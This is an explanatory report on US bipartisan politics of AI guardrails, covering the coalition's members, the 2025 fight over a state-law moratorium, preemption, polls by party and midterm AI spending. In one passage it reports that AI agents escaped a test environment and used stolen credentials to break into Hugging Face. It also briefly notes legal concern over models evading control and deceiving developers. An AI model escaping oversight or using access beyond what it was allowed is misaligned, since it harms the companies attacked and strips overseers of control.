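# Can bipartisan support for AI guardrails last without a serious AI disaster?

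## Who makes up the coalition for AI guardrails, and what would count as its survival?

The coalition for guardrails on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States includes people who agree on little else: right-wing populists, democratic socialists, evangelical pastors, trade unionists, parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death, and researchers who fear that AI systems could escape human control. Guardrails are legal duties on those who build or deploy AI, such as testing a system before release, reporting incidents, paying for the damage it does, or keeping it out of certain uses. The coalition formed without an AI disaster. By early December 2026, families had blamed chatbots for deaths and AI agents had broken into companies' computers, but no single incident had come near the scale of an industrial catastrophe.

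The coalition for AI guardrails is loose, with no leader and no common programme. The nearest thing to a shared text is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, national security adviser to Barack Obama; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; and unions of teachers and actors. The endorsers call for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. They also want companies to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thinking, and they want criminal penalties for some executives. The declaration does not rank these demands or specify whether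 Congress or the states should meet them, which probably helped so many people to sign.

### What the members want

Populist conservatives are the coalition's surprising members. Besides Bannon, they include Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. According to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, this wing worries about the power of a small, unaccountable elite and about what AI does to families, children and local communities. Its proposals tend to limit minors' access to chatbots and the building of data centres, and are vaguer on jobs. Some of the concern is religious. A campaign strategist told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the crux on the right is "man's place in the cosmos", the belief that God made humans in his image and nothing should supersede them. But not all churches want to halt AI. The Christian ministers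 who wrote to the White House in May 2025 hoped to see it "accelerating responsibly".

The range among Democrats is at least as wide. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with them, wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause the development of advanced AI, and he has planned a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, talks about robocalls and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people). In the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, she looked forward to a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership" in the technology. Sanders and Cantwell both favour guardrails, even though he wants to stop the most advanced kind of AI and she wants to speed AI up.

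State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, belong to both parties. Twenty-six of them asked Congress in September 2026 for federal oversight of safety testing and for government-led responses to incidents, with public findings (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026). They also asked Congress to preserve the states' power to oversee the industry, a request that concerns their own offices as well as AI.

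The organised groups have narrower aims, and most of them quarrel internally. Gage, in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, describes several of these disputes:

- Child-safety groups agree that companies should answer for harm to minors. Some want a duty of care (an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm) and checks on users' ages; civil-liberties organisations that share the worry regard age checks as an identity checkpoint on the internet.
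- Actors' and writers' unions want consent and pay when companies train AI on their members' work, while the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, has not settled on one position. More than 40 organisations did agree, in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), to press for rules on how employers use AI.
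- AI safety organisations fear catastrophe from the most capable systems. They divide between those who want development shut down and those closer to Anthropic, an AI developer that pays for campaigns in favour of regulation.

Gage also points out that "safety" means avoiding extinction for one group, preventing discrimination for another, and protecting children for a third. A bill that satisfies one of these groups may do nothing for another.

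The differences showed on 15 September 2026, when Sanders and Bannon spoke from the same stage in Washington. Both attacked the power of the technology companies, but Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, reported that Sanders favoured legislation, while Bannon preferred a presidential order because he thought legislation would take too long. The alliance began in shared opposition, and what the two men would enact together is less clear than what they oppose.

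### Preemption, and how many votes a law needs

The members came together in a fight over preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal law on the same subject. Congress can replace the states' rules with a national rule, or it can forbid the states to regulate and put nothing in place of their rules. Either way, the stakes are high for AI because Congress has legislated little, while the states had nearly 100 AI laws in mid-2025, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

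An ordinary federal bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate going (the filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. In the summer of 2025, Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and Democrats and their allies held 47. A guardrails bill backed by all 47 would therefore have needed 13 Republican senators to reach a final vote, and 20 to override a veto if all senators voted. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in the November 2026 midterms, according to the post-election edition of Gage's guide (2026), but Trump, who has backed preemption, holds the veto until January 2029.

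These rules favour whoever wants to stop something. Forty-one senators can block either a guardrail or a ban on guardrails. The one large exception is a budget bill passed through a procedure called reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, the provisions of such a bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Supporters of preemption tried reconciliation first.

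### The moratorium fight of 2025

On 11 May 2025, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published text for the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. One clause, quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10 year moratorium on state level AI enforcement*, barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. It included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was slowing American firms competing with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate hearing that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules.

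The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, after an edit that exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Serious opposition started only afterwards. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia and then a prominent Trump ally, said she had not known the clause was there and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

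In the Senate, the ban had to look like a budget measure. On 5 June the Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, published a version that tied it to $500 million in new broadband money, so that a state would have to refrain from regulating AI to get a share. By then a range of people were objecting. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and formerly Trump's press secretary, joined 16 other governors in a letter to congressional leaders that praised the bill but rejected the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed, and that the legislature could not act again for two years. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued the maker of a chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide, called the moratorium a licence to sell dangerous products "with impunity".

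Cruz spent the last weekend of June trying to win Blackburn's support for the moratorium. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes his offer to cut it from ten years to five and exempt child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitation of a performer's voice. Critics objected that the exemptions might not protect a state law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. On Monday night, 30 June, she dropped the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 after four the next morning, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium.

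The 99 votes overstate the coalition's size. Cruz himself was one of the 99, and a lobbyist who followed the night's events told Woolf that everyone had by then realised "the votes weren't there". Senators have little reason to go on record for a provision they know will fail. With all 47 Democrats opposed, only four Republicans were needed to strip the clause, and The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the result to a small rebellion of this kind.

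The senators' agreement was also narrow, because a senator could vote to strike the moratorium without favouring any guardrails. Several of the Republican objectors cared mostly about states' rights. Blackburn did not reject preemption as such, but she said in a statement to MeriTalk (*Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*) that until Congress had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

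### The ban comes back

Less than five months later, by 17 November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering whether to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, according to reports that Alvarez (2025) cites in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Trump backed the idea a day later. The defence bill is subject to the 60-vote rule, but Congress passes one every year, and few members like to vote against it. The same kinds of people objected again. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 25 November, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found Republicans "openly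 split".

That attempt failed too, and in December Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that directs his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal money from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that the order "neutered" the states. That overstates its legal force, because a president can make a state statute expensive to defend but cannot void it by order.

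In 2026, legislators moved from a bare moratorium on state AI laws to drafts that combined preemption with federal guardrails. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House version by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat; a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that went further, with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. These drafts are a harder problem for the coalition than the moratorium, which every member could oppose because it offered nothing in return. Some members may accept federal powers in exchange for state ones, but others, above all the attorneys general, have said they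 will not.

### Serious harm and lesser harm

Whether the coalition can last "without a disaster" depends on what counts as one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, supplies a usable line. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

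- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

From here on, "serious harm" means harm on that scale from a single AI incident. This definition uses California's numbers but not its list of causes. If a badly designed AI controller at a chemical plant killed 60 people, that would count whether or not SB 53 covered it.

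Because the definition covers only a single incident, it excludes harms spread across many events. If chatbots contributed to 60 suicides across the country over three years, the total would pass 50 deaths, but no single event would. Lost jobs and higher electricity bills are excluded for the same reason. Yet scattered harms like these brought many of the coalition's members into politics. Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress in September 2025 about their son Adam, who killed himself at 16 after, they say, a chatbot encouraged him. A different kind of lesser harm occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's legislators evidently thought such smaller events worth tracking, since they require developers to report a loss of control that injures even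 one person and, in some circumstances, a model's deception of its own developer that injures nobody.

### Three tests of survival

A coalition this loose will not dissolve on a particular day, so its survival needs a measure. Three tests serve here.

1. The voter test: majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters still favour guardrails. Worry about AI is related evidence, but a person can worry and still not want a law.
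2. The legislator test: members of both parties still vote for guardrails together, in numbers that could get a bill through. One Republican co-sponsor on a Democratic bill is a weak pass. Thirteen Republican senators, on the numbers of 2025, would have been a strong one.
3. The law test: legislatures pass guardrails, and the guardrails stay in force against repeal, preemption, lawsuits and threats to funding.

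The tests can give different results. In July 2025 the coalition passed the legislator test by a very wide margin but met only half of the law test, because the vote preserved state laws without creating a federal one. That December's executive order put those state laws at risk even though no voter or senator had changed sides. In a state governed by one party, that party can pass the law test with its own votes, so passing it there doesn't show that Republicans and Democrats still agree. A federal guardrail could outlast the coalition that enacted it, because repealing it would also take 60 Senate votes.

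## Do Republican and Democratic voters worry about AI equally, and has that lasted?

In June 2025, half of Republicans and half of Democrats said that AI worried them more than it excited them. The match was probably a coincidence of timing, because Republican worry was falling while Democratic worry was rising. Polls from 2026 mostly show Democrats as the more worried party. Support for guardrails has lasted better, since majorities in both parties still say the government has done too little to regulate AI. Those majorities can survive even as the parties drift apart, but a Republican majority of 58%, as in one poll from summer 2026, would be lost after a much smaller drop than a Democratic majority of 80%.

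### A falling line and a rising one

The longest record comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan organisation funded mainly by a charitable trust. Since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with independents who lean towards a party counted as members of it.

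| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | about 46 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 46 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 |

The party figures come from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, except the 2021 Republican figure, which is an estimate from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Tech Brew put the gap between the parties at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023.

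Overall worry about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, because it fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats.

The change in Pew's wording after 2021 probably didn't contribute to the later rise. In 2021, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do. When it first used the new wording, in December 2022, it got 38%, against 37% the year before. The jump to 52% came in the following eight months, when ChatGPT was new and in the news every day.

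### What a one-point gap can show

The one-point gap between the parties, 51% to 50%, is smaller than the margin of error for either group. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) lists 2,282 Republicans in that survey, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.3 points, and 2,553 Democrats, with a margin of plus or minus 2.2. A poll should land within its margin of error of the true figure 19 times in 20, if chance in choosing the sample is the only source of error.

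The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's figure, because both can be off. For separate groups, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2.3² + 2.2²) = √10.13 ≈ 3.2 points.

So the gap in June 2025 was one point, give or take 3.2. Democrats might have been four points more worried than Republicans, or Republicans two points more worried than Democrats. The gap is too small to show which party was more worried, or whether they were equally worried, but the survey rules out a gap like the 13 points of 2023.

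Pew's numbers are better evidence that each party's level of worry changed than that the two levels became equal. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists 1,513 Republicans (a margin of error of 2.8 points) and 1,826 Democrats (2.6 points) for the June 2026 survey. If the 2023 survey was as small, the nine-point fall among Republicans would have a margin of about 3.6 points, and the five-point rise among Democrats a margin of about 3.4. Chance would not easily produce changes that large.

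### Did the lines keep moving?

If Democrats' concern was overtaking Republicans' when the two were equal in 2025, Democrats should have been clearly more worried by 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, but it breaks that figure down by age and not by party. The total would be near 52% whether both parties stood at 52% or Democrats stood at 57% and Republicans at 47%.

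Other polls offer some evidence, of varying strength, that the parties have swapped places on which is more worried about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same panel twice in 2026 what effect AI would have on the country over ten years. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative effect in February and March, compared with 41% and 36% in June and July. With about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is roughly 7.5 points after allowing for weighting. Both gaps are smaller than that, so neither is safely distinguishable from zero. The summer result also doesn't independently confirm the spring one, because nearly everyone in the summer survey had answered in the spring.

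YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll for The Economist, reports a much wider gap. In it, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. This is the strongest sign that the parties have separated, but YouGov asked a different question from Pew's. These figures count only people who hold the most serious view, and a Republican who is more concerned than excited might still call the risks only somewhat serious. Part of the 24-point gap may be a difference in intensity that Pew's question would not have detected, even in 2025.

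A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 found a shift in the same direction. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. She highlighted rises of 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, but did not highlight one among Republicans.

Together, the polls suggest that Democrats have overtaken Republicans in worry about AI, though nobody has yet published a fourth party breakdown of Pew's question that would confirm it. The change of president is probably the cause. In 2023 AI was a new technology under Joe Biden, but by mid-2025 a Republican president had made American dominance in AI a national goal. Even then, half of Republicans were still more concerned than excited. Opinion in the country as a whole seems to have changed little. Scripps News' *Most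 Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, compared with 63% in a Pew poll in February, before the summer's incidents.

The gap between the parties also depends on the harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for privacy, and 66% and 57% expected it to be bad for children's safety online. The gap was wider on jobs (16 points) and the environment (21 points). The parties were divided on the environment long before AI, so voters may have carried over their old positions. Privacy and child safety have little or no such history, which helps explain why so many bipartisan bills start there.

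### Wanting rules

Polls on AI measure four things that headlines often conflate: worry about AI, support for rules, trust in government, and opinions of AI companies. A voter can want rules but distrust the government that would write them, or like OpenAI and still want the law to require it to test its models.

Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the spring of 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little. By the summer, 80% and 58% did. The Republican figures have a margin of error of between five and six points, so Republicans could have been evenly split in the spring, but the summer result is a fairly secure majority. It is uncertain whether support grew. Among all adults, that share rose by 2.5 points, and Annenberg's range for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2.

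These numbers pass the voter test, but the two parties don't share the view equally. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, an account of the spring survey, reported that the parties held this view "in roughly equal measure", but the figures it gave further down were 77% and 53%. Those are majorities in both parties, with a 24-point gap between them.

Other polls do find the parties almost level. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Cawley (2026), in *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party*, listed its results:

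- 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought that the industry needs guardrails.
- 88% and 83% wanted a guaranteed off switch.
- 84% and 83% thought companies shouldn't build such systems until people can control them.
- 72% in each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release.

In July, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test of AI developers.

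The party gap was 22 points in Annenberg's summer survey but five or less in AIPI's, although the two polls took place within weeks of each other. The samples differ, since one covers adults and the other likely voters, but the questions probably matter more. AIPI asked about safeguards that are hard to dislike. Few people will oppose an off switch when nobody has told them what it would cost or whether it would work. Annenberg asked people to judge "the government", which in 2026 was led by Trump. A Republican who would like AI companies to test their products may still be reluctant to say that his own side has done too little. In that survey, 31% of Republicans chose "about the right amount", compared with 12% of Democrats.

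If that is right, Annenberg's question overstates how far the parties disagree about rules, and AIPI's questions overstate how solid the agreement is. The survey firm Verasight's results fall in between, with voters in both parties favouring some regulation but Democrats favouring it much more intensely. For the coalition, this difference in intensity may matter more than the difference in numbers, because party leaders can more easily talk their voters out of a mild preference. Even voters who favour a rule may not base their vote on it.

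### Trusting the government and liking the companies

Trust in the government to regulate AI has shifted most clearly by party, because Republicans and Democrats have changed places. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compared a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 with one from 2024. The table shows the percentage who had little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2026 | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2026 |
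|---|---|---|---|---|
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

In 2024, with Biden in office, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt US regulation of AI. Two years later, Democrats were the more doubtful party by 13 points. The switch had begun soon after Trump returned to office. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so.

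Voters' answers evidently depend in part on who is in the White House. Democrats still want regulation despite their distrust. In the same weeks of early 2026, 74% of them told Pew that they lacked confidence in the government, and 77% told Annenberg that it had done too little. These answers are consistent, because people who want rules but doubt that this administration will write them would give both.

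Yet distrust complicates a bargain in Congress. Many of the 2026 drafts would trade state powers for federal ones, whose effectiveness depends on the officials who use them. Democratic voters who want guardrails could reasonably distrust Trump's appointees to enforce them, and Republican voters could reasonably distrust a Democratic administration's appointees after 2028. But 61% of Republicans lacked confidence in the government even when their own party ran it, which suggests that they would doubt its competence whichever party won.

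Republicans and Democrats have also split in their views of AI companies. Pew found the parties one point apart in 2024 on whether companies will develop AI responsibly, and 12 points apart in 2026. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also score higher among Republicans.

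Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of one point. It first entered the ranking in 2026, the year Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute could have lowered its standing with Republicans and raised it with Democrats, cancelling the rightward lean seen in other firms' scores, but Anthropic has no earlier score to check this against.

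The same poll gives reason not to overstate the split. The Washington Times wrote that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but it also reported that 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. The trend matters more for guardrails than the current gap between the parties. If Republicans come to see OpenAI or Nvidia as part of their own side, a law that burdens those companies will be easier to present as an attack on that side.

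### What wording does

Sponsors influence polls mainly by choosing the questions. AIPI, which wants stricter rules, asked about off switches. Fox News has a conservative audience, but it employs a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly, which guards against loaded questions better than using a single firm with a known leaning. Pew and Annenberg have no stake in a particular bill. Even pollsters with no obvious stake, though, can get different results because they offer different answer choices.

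Answers to the question of who should regulate AI, which bears directly on preemption, have varied with the options offered. In the spring of 2026, Annenberg asked adults to choose between the federal government and state governments. They preferred the federal government by 52% to 15%, with a third unsure, and it led among both Republicans (47% to 15%) and Democrats (57% to 15%). Supporters of preemption could cite this result. But when Fox News gave voters a longer list a few months earlier, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Most voters have probably not thought about which level of government should regulate AI, and pick from whatever options the interviewer reads out.

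The race with China is the main argument that opponents of guardrails put to Republicans, so questions that mention it test Republican support harder than questions about off switches do. In the Fox News poll, according to Balara, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed. The result is good for the coalition, but "careful" is an attractive word, and the question left out what would happen if China won.

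The parties differ when the question is only about leadership. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Many Republicans must want AI to be developed carefully and also want America to be first. Opponents of a particular guardrail will tell them that they have to choose. Neither poll shows which they would choose, because neither included a question about whether voters would accept, say, a three-month delay for safety tests if a Chinese company could release its model in the meantime.

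These polls also mostly leave out drawbacks. The closest they come is a question about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, which can bring noise and higher electricity bills to people nearby. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans in Annenberg's surveys. No other question that Annenberg repeated moved nearly as much. Voters may not be as firm about duties on AI developers, because the drawbacks of data centres come from letting AI expand, whereas a rule on developers might itself have drawbacks for voters. Daron Shaw, the Republican half of Fox News' polling team, said in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) that attitudes about regulation "remain fluid".

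### Party without ideology

The American gap could have a lasting cause, such as the right's general dislike of regulation, or a temporary one, such as which party holds power. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) helps to distinguish between them. It draws on a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, who rated from one to seven how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was strong in all seven countries, with the United States among the highest. People who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive. Left-right ideology made no significant difference.

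The two political scientists also ran an experiment in which respondents saw pairs of invented proposals and picked one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether a government or the companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let them measure how much each feature affected people's choices. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and again ideology did not affect it.

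This is some of the best evidence that conservatism itself doesn't make people oppose AI rules, but it is limited as evidence about Republicans. The estimates for ideology pool all seven countries, and only 2,012 of the respondents were American, so the average could hide a real divide in the United States. Ideology is also not the same as party. And people can agree that AI "requires regulation" without supporting a particular law or the officials who would enforce it.

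Still, the study fits the American polls fairly well. Party gaps are small when pollsters ask about a specific safeguard and larger when they ask about the current government. In Annenberg's spring survey, Republicans and Democrats were also 65 points apart on how Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would compare in handling AI regulation, according to ScienceBlog. That is nearly three times the gap on whether the government has done too little. It was still the smallest gap on any issue in the survey (immigration's was 75 points), and 24% thought the two would have done about the same job on AI, against 7% on immigration.

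Naming two politicians is a crude party cue, a signal from a party's leaders that shows its voters which side of an issue is theirs. So far the signals on AI itself have been mixed, with Trump on one side and Hawley, Blackburn and Bannon on the other. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see less danger in AI are less keen to regulate it. If Republican leaders signal more clearly that the danger is small, and their voters believe them, support for guardrails may fall even if no one argues against guardrails.

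## Do voters act on their worry about AI, and which complaints move them?

Majority support for guardrails has little power if hardly anyone bases their vote on the issue. Political scientists call the weight an issue has in people's votes its salience, which is different from how many people hold a view on it. Voters have one vote for each office, and they also weigh prices, immigration, party loyalty and dislike of the other candidate when they cast it. A Republican in Congress who opposes guardrails can therefore disregard the 58% of Republicans who say the government has done too little, as long as few of them would switch sides or stay home over it. In 2013, the Senate blocked wider background checks on gun buyers although polls put public support near 90%. The usual explanation is that opponents cared more about the issue than supporters did.

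The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of AI's salience, and at first sight the results contradict each other.

### One percent, and 40 contests out of 41

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). In an NBC News poll the month before, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue (Reason, *It was a data center election after all*, 2026).

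Yet on election day, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters passed 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that favoured the centres, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The opponents' one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and some other developments.

Both results can be true because a ballot measure lets people vote on a data centre separately from the issues they care about more. An Ohioan who cared most about grocery prices could vote on prices in the Senate race and still vote against the data centre further down the ballot. A Republican who wanted to oppose the data centre through the Senate race might have had to vote for a Democrat. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans in the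 exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

The same exit polls seem to suggest that the issue matters to far more voters than Cygnal's 1%. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a finding that 56% of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote for Congress. But a voter can have several major factors and only one top issue, and people tend to call an issue important once an interviewer has named it. Cygnal's question, however, probably understates the effect. As Reason points out, voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity, and someone angry about a power bill would likely have chosen the cost of living from a list of issues.

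The 41 contests were also not representative of the country. They took place where somebody had already proposed a data centre or organised against one, and 21 were in Ohio, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Nine of the 41 were only advisory. But opposition extended beyond those towns. Trapnell also reports an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

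Even 1% can matter in a close race. If AI decides the vote of 1% of the electorate, and four in five of them choose the same candidate, that candidate gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 percentage points on the opponent, compared with an even split. At NBC's 3%, the gain would be 1.8 points. Those are upper limits, since many of these voters would have supported the same candidate anyway. In Mississippi's Senate race, a few dozen votes separated the candidates the next morning, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026), so a gain of half a point would have settled it. The same gain would have changed little in most other places, because Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats in a general revolt against Trump's party.

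### What the AI money did

The industry had prepared for AI to matter more. It worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). That is a lot for a new lobby but only about 2% of the $3.69 billion that outside groups spent on congressional races (Semblen, *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, 2026).

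Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. By April, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards and has heavy backing from Anthropic, though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred an associated nonprofit from using the company's gifts for elections. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

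The networks fought hardest over one Democrat, Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in the June primary for a safe House seat in New York City. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge found that the race took about two-fifths of the networks' spending on the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a friendlier member of Congress. The tech writer Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would hardly affect AI law, and that the money was meant to send a message to other candidates.

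In the general election, the networks mostly avoided close races. The table shows some contests in which they or smaller AI groups took a side. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, but Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million.

| Race | AI group's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's affiliates | Graham lost |
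| Michigan, Senate | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost in November |
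| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

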